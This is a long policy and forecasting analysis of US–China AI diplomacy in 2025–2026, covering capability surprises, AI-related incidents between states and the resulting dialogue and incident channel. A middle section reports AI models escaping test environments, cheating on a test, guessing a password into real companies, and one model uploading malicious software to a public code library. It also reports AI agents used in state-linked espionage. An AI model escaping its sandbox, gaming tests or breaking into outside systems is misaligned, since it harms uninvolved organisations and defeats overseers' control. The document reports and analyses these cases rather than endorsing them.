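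On November 30, Anthropic went beyond limits on release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it is weak evidence that surprises cause restraint. The delay could still reflect the experience of the past year, which included several companies' models entering outside systems during tests.

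The delay is small compared with what a training agreement would require. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues, and other companies made no matching commitment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. It may be more useful as an example to governments, which may find a longer joint pause easier to imagine if a company can halt a training run, improve its security and resume without losing its position, and harder if competitors overtake it.

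An agreement between rivals would have to give each government some assurance about what the other was doing. The executive order, OpenAI's restrictions and Anthropic's delay do not provide that, because an American president or company can reverse them without consulting Beijing, as the Commerce Department did with its own order in June.

### How many surprises would count as triggers

Suppose an event counts only if senior officials in both Washington and Beijing publicly treat the advance as a security danger. R1 does not qualify because China welcomed it, and the mathematical results do not qualify because neither government presented them as a danger. So far, only senior US officials have publicly treated the cryptographic discoveries as a security danger. Mythos comes closest to qualifying, but Li, who gave one of the clearest Chinese reactions, is not a senior official. There was therefore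 at most one qualifying event in 2025 and 2026.

A 15% chance over the four years from 2027 to 2030 is about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of a qualifying event in 2025 or 2026 would have been only about 8%. If Mythos counts as a qualifying event, there is reason to doubt that the published range is high enough.

Laplace's rule gives a rough alternative. If one of the two past years had a qualifying event, the chance of none in the next four years is:

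(2/4) × (3/5) × (4/6) × (5/7) = 1/7

That leaves an 86% chance of at least one event. If neither past year counts, the chance of at least one by the end of 2030 is 57%. The 57% figure comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption, because two years without an event are little evidence. Someone who had good reasons to start at 4% a year, and who doesn't count Mythos as an event, could reasonably stay near 15%. The dispute is then mainly over how Beijing saw Mythos, and better evidence about Chinese officials could help settle it.

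### Whether repeated surprises lose their effect

Each surprise gives people reason to expect more. If they learn quickly enough, later advances of the same size will no longer surprise them, and so will lack one of the conditions for an effective warning shot.

Experts seem to be revising their expectations of AI slowly, which leaves plenty of room for further surprises. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from mid-2025 with answers from the weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. Panelists rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a scale of up to 10, where 8 is comparable to electricity. The average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

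Governments reacted visibly to R1, strongly to Mythos, hardly at all to the mathematics, and then within days to the cryptography findings, so their responses did not weaken with each episode. The subject of the advance explains this pattern better than the number of earlier surprises. Security agencies have staff, budgets and prepared advice for a threat to encryption, but they had nothing comparable ready for a proof about fluids.

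A series of surprises could even help if each one improves the available policies. Officials were already moving to post-quantum standards because of quantum computers, so they could respond to the AI discoveries by speeding up an existing plan. Roussel and colleagues argue that repeated alarms gradually make a pause more attractive. This is plausible for the same reason, but alarm would have to build up in Beijing as well as in Washington.

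The greater risk may be that governments become good at handling surprises alone. Early access to models, restricted releases and faster software repairs reduce the damage from the next advance. They also reduce the pressure to negotiate, much as the conventions adopted after Chernobyl left governments less to agree on after Fukushima. But domestic measures can't stop a rival from training a dangerous model, so a government that relied on them might not realize how much it needed an agreement until a rival caused the next surprise.

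## AI-related incidents between states since 2025

AI has already played a part in several hostile acts between states. Most were espionage, and AI is not known to have started a war. The 5–10% estimate for an AI-related international incident is either far too low or about right, depending mainly on which of these events count as one.

### How an incident could begin and spread

Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. The paper came out of a dialogue between American and Chinese experts that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019.

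Suppose a naval drone mistakes a fishing boat for an armed vessel. The initiation is the mistake, which could come from an ordinary error in the model, an error engineers cannot trace, or a distorted signal. The action is the drone opening fire, and the effect is the crew's death. The boat's government sees the attack but not its cause, so it may respond as though someone had ordered the attack. If that response also relies on AI, a second system can fail and make the crisis worse.

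Cyberattacks are usually deliberate. Sisson separates intentional attacks that disrupt or destroy another state's systems from accidental or unauthorised ones, but the victim may not be able to tell them apart. It may also be unable to tell when a model has acted outside its operators' intent. Sisson's phases concern military systems, so they do not strictly cover a company's model that breaks into a foreign ministry during a test. The ministry's government might still hold the company's home country responsible.

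Sabotage of a data centre targets AI but need not use it, since an ordinary missile could do the damage. Such an attack is an AI-related incident only if AI counts as playing a material part in an attack by being the reason for it.

Sisson notes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of a particular AI-powered military crisis, or of a broad category of crises. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the dialogue, agrees and attributes this to a lack of data on real AI failures in military settings. Sisson suggests that governments could instead set priorities by counting foreseeable scenarios or by asking which technologies are closest to use. Neither method produces a probability, because a longer list of scenarios does not make a crisis more likely. The 5–10% range is therefore only a judgement, though it can be partly checked against recent events.

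### Espionage with AI agents

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries among the targets. The hackers broke into a handful of the 30 organisations.

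AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and in one example the operator spent two to ten minutes on a stage that took the model one to four hours. The model's results were also exaggerated and sometimes fabricated, so the hackers had to check them. The hackers relied mostly on standard security tools, which suggests that a skilled human team could have carried out the same intrusions more slowly, so AI's main contribution was probably scale.

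Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its full report does not explain how it identified the group. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reported that Anthropic had "high confidence" in the attribution and that independent agencies had not confirmed it. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the attribution "unfounded speculation". Russia was also under suspicion, since Google had recently seen Russian military hackers use AI to write malicious software, according to Newsmax's *Foreign Spies Deploying AI in Cyberattacks* (2025).

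A year later, suspected Chinese hackers reached more sensitive targets. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* describes suspected break-ins at several American agencies, including the CIA and FBI, with an AI tool called Artex. According to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, the breached CIA system held no classified information, and investigators had not yet established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive. The same or other hackers had also used Artex against more than 200 other organisations worldwide, including foreign ministries and defence companies.

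The evidence against China is circumstantial. LB.ua's *NYT* (2026) reports that American specialists relied on the hours when the hackers were active and the kinds of networks they chose. The use of Artex does not identify the attackers. A Chinese engineer released the tool in summer 2026 to help organisations defend themselves, as Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* explains, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 publicly exposed installations. Microsoft linked a China-aligned group to other Artex attacks, but that does not prove the same group broke into the American agencies.

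President Trump played the matter down, saying "We spy on China, they spy on us" and that he thought the United States did it better. The Chinese embassy denied involvement and, in the same statement, called for new international rules on cybersecurity. Espionage is a weak trigger for an agreement, even when AI makes it faster, because both governments practise it and neither wants to give it up.

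### Theft and attacks on infrastructure

The largest financial loss came in late October 2026, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Binance's investigation, the hackers prepared for months, used sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool belonging to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

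AI therefore seems to have played a smaller part in the theft than in the 2025 espionage campaign, although the loss was enormous. The victim was a company, so the theft counts as an incident between states only if attacks on private businesses do. Any agreement would need the cooperation of a suspected attacker that has little reason to cooperate, as was the case after the WannaCry attack of 2017.

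On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI tools since at least October to attack critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement organisations with limited human involvement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* notes that American agencies had not publicly confirmed that China was behind the recent government breaches. The warning concerned probing systems and stealing data, which the public is much less likely to notice than power or water being cut off.

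The FBI had given more detail in November. According to Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı*, it said that both criminals and state-backed hackers were using Artex, and that an intruder with the tool could go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. One attack reportedly exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people at a South Korean financial institution. If both groups use Artex, its use in an attack does little to show whether the attack was an incident between states.

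Attacks linked to Iran affected American water systems in 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February. *FBI working with private sector and US allies* (Combs, 2026) quotes an FBI official warning about criminals' growing use of AI, but the bureau later clarified that he was not referring to the water attacks, so they cannot yet count as AI-related. They also would not be a good test of how a cyberattack affects diplomacy, because the United States and Iran were already at war.

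### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Models from four American companies broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and the companies disclosed the break-ins between July and September 2026. These accidents are the clearest cases of AI causing harm that its operators did not intend. Nobody has publicly identified a foreign government among the victims, so the accidents are not known to have been incidents between states.

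The models reached the internet in different ways. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to escape their test environment and cheat on the test, whereas human error had left Anthropic's models connected. One of Anthropic's models stole data from a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google's Gemini made a similar mistake and guessed a password to get in. It entered three companies' systems in all and stopped each time.

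Human error only partly explains the Anthropic cases. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of code, and 15 systems installed it. The model's reasoning repeatedly included the claim that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic recreated parts of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A better-isolated test would have prevented the break-ins, as would a model that acted on the evidence that it was not in a simulation.

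The delay in discovering the accidents is the most worrying part for relations between states. One break-in happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. If a Chinese ministry had been the victim, and had noticed the intrusion in February and traced it to an American company, Anthropic could not have explained it, because nobody there knew about it. In an emergency call between the two governments, American officials would have sincerely denied it, and Beijing would have had good reason to disbelieve them.

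Chinese models could cause the same problem in reverse. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped from a British government test environment in August 2026 but did not try to break into anyone else's systems. Anyone can download and run Kimi K3, so an attack by a copy of it would not by itself implicate Moonshot or the Chinese government.

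Reactions in China mixed concern about AI with criticism of the United States. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* describes a neutral, technical account in a newspaper published by China's science ministry, while state-led social media channels publicized that Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model for help. An expert quoted in Global Times' *Chinese oepn-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* blamed America's closed approach to AI development.

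On September 13, a more senior official, China's state security minister Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Senior officials in both governments have now publicly expressed alarm, so Mythos seems to qualify as a capability-surprise trigger, and the rough 86% chance of another by the end of 2030 is a better starting point than 57%.

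Some former American officials likewise took the accidents as a reason to worry about China. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Daniel Remler, who worked on AI policy at the State Department, predicted "a Chinese Mythos" by early 2027 and called for better defences. The accidents also added to a debate about restraint. Anthropic's chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown, and the heads of some rival companies supported it, although Trump and others opposed new regulation. Neither espionage campaign seems to have prompted a comparable proposal from AI companies, which fits the theory that accidents are better triggers for agreements than attacks are.

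### The Minab school strike

In the deadliest incident, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran. At least 168 people died, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Later reports put the number of children killed at 123.

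There is little doubt about which country fired the missiles, but how much AI contributed is disputed. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. The system included Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

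The original error was human. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. An American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the military kept listing the school as a naval facility. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the available reporting does not show that AI independently decided to attack the school.

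Staff may still have missed a chance to catch the mistake because they relied on AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation, some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming assault, which left less time to check targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

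Without Maven, the database would still have been wrong, and American forces might have hit the school anyway. But they struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and a slower process might have given someone time to notice a playground in recent satellite images. The public evidence does not show which is more likely.

The diplomatic response concerned the conduct of the war. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes, and Washington denied it. Iran's embassy in Austria demanded punishment for the commanders, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. More than 120 Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI had selected the school, but this was a domestic inquiry, far short of a negotiation between the two governments at war.

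Mistakes by AI targeting systems are common enough that more deaths are likely. Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time, according to Pentagon data reported by Military Times. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company makes semi-autonomous drones for Ukraine, said that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Such errors usually happen during an existing war, where another wrongly chosen target is unlikely to be seen as a new kind of crisis.

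### How the threshold changes the 5–10%

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 give very different answers at different thresholds. The chances below are rough judgements for the four years from 2027 to 2030:

| What counts as an incident | Cases in 2025 and 2026 | Chance of another by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers use AI against organisations in another country | The 2025 espionage campaign, probably the Artex breaches, and others | Nearly certain |
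| AI contributes to deaths in an attack by one state on another | Minab, if overreliance on AI is enough | Probably above 50% |
| An AI error starts a lethal clash between states at peace | None known | Much lower, and very uncertain |

The 5–10% range is clearly too low at the lowest threshold. It is also hard to defend at the middle threshold, because armed forces now widely use AI to select targets. The range is plausible only under a strict test, such as requiring that AI cause a lethal clash that would not otherwise have happened.

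Two years without such a clash are almost no evidence about its probability. The midpoint of the range, a 7.5% chance over four years, is about 1.9% a year. At that rate, two years would pass without a clash 96% of the time. At 10% a year, the chance of a clash over the next four years would be 34%, but two years would still pass without one 81% of the time.

Requiring official confirmation would also lower the estimate. If a lethal incident with a decisive contribution from AI has a 40% chance of happening by 2030, but investigators publicly confirm AI's role in only one such case in five, a forecast that requires confirmation should be 8%. These numbers are invented, but the Pentagon's unpublished investigation of Minab shows why the difference matters. A 5–10% estimate could be right for incidents that governments acknowledge but much too low for all incidents.

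Better scenarios might narrow the uncertainty. Kitsch Liao, a China analyst at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start a war, escalate a conflict or prolong one. To estimate more than the final probability, a forecaster needs to know how often a system makes a dangerous error, how often people fail to stop it, and how often the other side retaliates before learning the cause.

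Liao does not expect small failures to lead to an agreement. He predicts that fatal AI mistakes will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", and wants governments to work through the scenarios before that happens. The lack of an agreement after Minab is consistent with his view, although a war is an unusually bad time to seek one.

### Why governments may blame each other instead of AI

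A severe incident would probably make people angrier at the rival than at the technology. Iran blamed American commanders for Minab, and China's security minister warned about American models in particular. RAND's players likewise focused on China when they thought it was behind an AI-run attack.

The state responsible for an attack may also not want to blame AI. Doing so might make the attack look less deliberate, but it would mean admitting that the state's weapons were unreliable. After Minab, former American military officials said that humans, not AI, were to blame. If the attacker defends its technology and the victim blames the attacker, neither government has much reason to propose limits on AI.

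One exception is the American senator Chris Murphy, who responded to the 2025 espionage campaign by calling for AI regulation to become an immediate national priority. His reaction shows that a hostile act by a rival can turn some politicians against the technology. But he was asking for domestic regulation, and a country that feels under attack may be reluctant to accept limits unless its attacker accepts them too.

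Sun suggests adding technical checks to crisis communication channels so that officials can tell a malfunction from a hostile act. Colin Kahl, an American participant in the same dialogue, proposes standard procedures for communicating after a military AI system has unintended effects. The new US–China incident channel might eventually carry such messages.

An attacker could falsely blame an attack on a malfunction. Kahl points out that outsiders would find it extremely hard to tell whether a drone uses AI. To prove that an attack was an accident, a government might have to show its rival how the weapon works when it has the most reason to keep that secret.

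## The US–China agreements of 2026 and what led to them

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks about AI and set up a channel for incidents. According to the American government, their presidents also agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions. These agreements are the best recent test of how rivals respond to AI shocks, but relations had begun to improve before the shocks.

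### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement afterwards. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Governments had paid more attention to AI since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but no particular surprise or incident prompted either step. The two governments can evidently take the most limited steps, such as holding talks and affirming a shared principle, without a crisis.

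Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. On May 14, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced there that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Five days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to a government dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The American description was more ambitious, since a protocol suggests rules and a dialogue only requires meetings.

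The two governments described the rest of the summit differently too. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their statements and found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine, a result Liu calls "a mutually useful ambiguity". An ambiguous promise to talk is easy to make because each government can present it to its own public as it likes, but officials can't use an emergency procedure until the two sides resolve the ambiguity.

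### The Washington summit

The governments worked on the details during trade negotiations. On September 20 Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes a day of economic consultations and mentions AI in one sentence at the end. But *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats.

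Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account of the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council promised it "in November 2026".

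The White House called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and said both leaders had agreed to use the term, though the Chinese text still calls the dialogue an AI dialogue. "Super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the dialogue is not specifically about systems that vastly exceed human abilities.

The channel belongs at the notification level, but the published texts omit most of the details it would need to work. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end.

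Outside AI, the presidents agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces and extended their trade truce by two months, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Analysts told CBS that the summit produced no major breakthrough and that its value lay in the working groups it set up.

### The unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, around the time of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In a speech on November 10, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both aims fit the communication rungs.

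The main announcement after the meeting went further. On November 20 Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described a narrower rule in the same interview, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

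The broad version could apply to software that suggests hundreds of targets a day, while the narrow one might require only that a president or general approve the operation as a whole. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Trump administration has not explained whether a commander would have to confirm each attack. Even the broad version might not have prevented the attack on the school in Minab, because the available reporting does not show that AI chose to attack it without human approval.

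Only the American side has described a military rule. VOA reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement from the talks. According to Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's account, but it includes no limit on weapons.

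On the same day, Trump and Xi put another security principle in writing. They and Russian President Vladimir Putin signed up to a joint declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That sentence dates from a 1985 meeting between Reagan and Gorbachev, so the three governments did not have to draft it. A rule on military AI would need new wording, and the lack of a text suggests that the US and China had not agreed on any.

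If the two governments write the understanding down, it could become a ban on a particular use of AI, which would be a restrictive agreement. For now it is closer to the 2024 nuclear statement, though it covers more kinds of military action. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Both are still developing autonomous weapons, and in September US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

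| Step | What the governments agreed | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | To exchange views on AI | Talks |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Humans control the use of nuclear weapons | Slightly above talks |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold a government dialogue | Talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | To continue the dialogue and set up an incident channel | Talks and notification |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions, on the American account | Slightly above talks, because nothing is in writing |

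### What the two sides refused

The day after Xi's visit to Washington, Trump ruled out slowing AI development. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and accused China of wanting to stop American progress. He also opposed sharing much with China because he thought the United States was at least a year ahead. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

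By November Trump was speaking more favorably about rules. He said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations and would work on them together, but that he would not accept any that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, also quotes him announcing "joint guardrails" and then telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". A leader who believes the second statement will find it hard to accept any guardrail that might make him lose the lead.

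American chip policy supports the same conclusion. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The Treasury Department helped write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, so Bessent, who heads the department, was both in charge of the AI dialogue and involved in restricting China's ability to compete. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in a state-owned newspaper, had criticised this combination of talks and restrictions a few days earlier.

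On the Chinese side, the clearest public rejection of a slowdown comes from Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. He told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fear should not lead to restrictions on progress. According to SIA.ru's Russian report *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, he would limit only systems that could exceed the bounds of their design or change their own goals. Gao does not negotiate for Beijing, but nothing in the official Chinese statements supports a slowdown either.

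Gao's exception could still matter. American companies have found their own models breaking out of tests, so both countries have some reason to limit systems that act outside their instructions. An agreement on such systems would impose restrictions without capping training in general. The two sides would first have to agree on how to recognise such a system.

### Whether the channel works and the dialogue has met

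By December 5, neither government had announced that the incident channel was working. On November 10, Bessent said the two countries were establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Shenzhen meeting produced no public list of contacts and no public definition of an incident.

The two countries have probably held one round of the dialogue. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, counts the September talks between Bessent and He as the first round and dates the second to November 27. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, still described the second round as due in November. No public report that the second round took place had appeared by December 5.

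The governments could still claim to have kept their promise. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) says the White House's reference to a November exchange apparently meant the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. But two presidents discussing AI for part of a summit cannot do the work of technical experts. Abiri wants the next discussions to cover what developers must do before they release a system, which would require far more preparation.

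The military memorandum is also unfinished. American and Chinese defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on November 2 and 3, and a second group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. But the Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports slow progress amid disagreements within the Trump administration. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Florida in December, giving both sets of negotiators another deadline.

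A forecaster asked in December 2026 whether the two countries have an AI incident channel should answer only that they have agreed to create one, though a delay of a few months does not mean the channel has failed.

### Was it the trade thaw?

Relations began to improve with trade. In October 2025 Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a one-year truce in their dispute over tariffs, rare earths and technology exports. Nicholas Burns, a former American ambassador to China, had told the Los Angeles Times to expect no more than "an uneasy trade truce" (*Trade deal or trade truce?*, 2025). Trump also announced in Busan that he would visit China in April and that Xi would then come to the United States, according to Euro2day's Greek report *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*. The presidents had planned the first two summits of 2026 about five months before Anthropic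 announced Mythos.

Officials in Beijing treat the AI dialogue as part of the thaw. In September the foreign ministry called it integral to "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) interprets Xi's emphasis on strategic stability as an attempt to extend the trade truce and gain time. Minval Politika's *Китай готовится к завершению эпохи разрядки* summarises a Foreign Affairs article arguing that many Chinese specialists expect relations to worsen after Trump leaves office, if not before. Beijing therefore wants practical achievements that a future American president might keep. An AI channel would serve that purpose even if no AI system had alarmed Chinese officials.

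The range of agreements also supports this explanation. Within a few months, the two governments set up a Board of Trade, resumed regular military contacts and promised a memorandum on military crises. They also made a deal on coal imports, which AI shocks cannot explain. The most likely common cause of agreements on so many subjects is that both leaders wanted better relations.

The thaw explains less well why AI safety joined the agenda when it did. Relations were already improving by the Busan meeting in October 2025, but accounts of that meeting mention no dialogue on AI risks. They describe deals on rare earths, fentanyl, port fees and TikTok, and some discussion of chips. Something between then and May 2026 made AI safety important enough to add to a crowded agenda.

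### Was it Mythos?

Mythos is the obvious candidate for a capability surprise that triggered the agreements. Anthropic announced it on April 7, and Bessent announced the planned protocol five weeks later. MacCarthy and Schonander consider Mythos the turning point. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent talked about Mythos while discussing AI guardrails with China, and that he predicted similar "step function" gains in models from Google and OpenAI. His department was working with the 11 largest American banks to fix vulnerabilities in their software.

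Because of that work, Bessent's leadership of the AI talks does not favour one explanation over the other. One argument for the thaw is that a treasury secretary and a vice-premier in charge of trade led the talks, which suggests that AI was added to trade diplomacy. But the Treasury was also responsible for protecting banks from the abilities that Mythos had revealed, so Bessent had reasons to raise AI with China in either role.

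The two sides also disagree about Washington's motives for the talks. Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be any discussions if China were ahead in AI. In July, Chinese state media and commentators said nearly the opposite, that the United States wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026), which mentions China's new AI partnerships with 28 countries. Each side described itself as the stronger one, as governments usually do in public.

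If Bessent was sincere, his willingness to talk depended on an American lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution likewise told AFP that Trump's confidence in that lead gave him more freedom to approve discussions. A Chinese breakthrough could therefore end the talks. Yet that is when an agreement would be most stable according to the race model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a pause is easier to sustain between equals. Mythos was an American surprise, so it gives little indication of how Washington would respond to a Chinese one.

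### Incidents and appeals from technology leaders

The break-ins by American models during tests came too late to explain the dialogue. The companies disclosed them between July and September, after the two governments had agreed to hold talks. The espionage campaign of 2025 came early enough, but China denied involvement, and officials do not seem to have given it as a reason for the dialogue.

Incidents better explain the channel, which appeared in the published agreements only in September, after the companies' disclosures. OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government data portal, so at least one accident reached a foreign government's system. In The Straits Times' preview of the talks, the researcher Christopher LaRoche uses OpenAI's accidents to explain why a hotline could help. If American AI agents entered sensitive Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would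 convince Beijing that it had not ordered an attack.

Bessent said the aim was to prevent misunderstandings, which fits this explanation, but he did not name the accidents as the cause. The channel could also have grown out of the safety protocol he announced in May. If records of that proposal show that American officials had already asked for incident alerts in spring, the summer's accidents at most added urgency.

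Calls from technology leaders have a similar problem with timing, because they came months after Trump had agreed to the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that the September agreement followed weeks of growing calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter regulation. The heads of several American AI companies had supported a slowdown. These appeals may have made a modest agreement look more attractive to Trump, but he rejected the slowdown.

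On November 22, three days after the Shenzhen meeting, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared it and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. These appeals came too late to affect the meeting. If anything, they show that the understanding reached there had not satisfied people who wanted restraint.

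| Explanation | Dialogue agreed in May | Channel agreed in September | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade thaw | Strong for the occasion | Strong for the occasion | Did not put AI safety on the agenda in Busan |
| Mythos and similar advances | Plausible for the subject | Plausible | No record of what officials planned before April |
| AI accidents | Too late | Plausible for the form | No official has named them as the cause |
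| Technology leaders | Too late | Possibly some effect | Trump rejected their main request |

### How much credit Mythos deserves

The most plausible account combines two of these explanations. The thaw gave the presidents regular meetings and a reason to announce results, and Mythos made AI an attractive subject for one of them. This matches Kingdon's theory of policy windows.

A simple calculation shows how much remains uncertain. Suppose that the chance of an AI dialogue at the Beijing summit was 40% without Mythos and 70% with it, and that Mythos could not have prevented a dialogue that would otherwise have happened. Given that the governments did agree, the chance that they would not have done so without Mythos is:

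(0.70 − 0.40) ÷ 0.70 = 43%

If the chance of a dialogue without Mythos was only 20%, the estimate rises to 71%, and if it was 60%, the estimate falls to 14%. The Busan agreements did not include an AI dialogue, which suggests the chance was low. The Geneva talks of 2024 suggest it was higher, because they took place without a shock and while relations were worse. Close to even odds seems reasonable for the dialogue, but the evidence does not justify much confidence in that estimate.

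The odds are harder to judge for the channel because the accidents and the leaders' appeals also came before it. The thaw was probably necessary for both agreements. It is hard to imagine Xi making a state visit to Washington, and leaving with an AI agreement, at the height of the 2025 tariff dispute.

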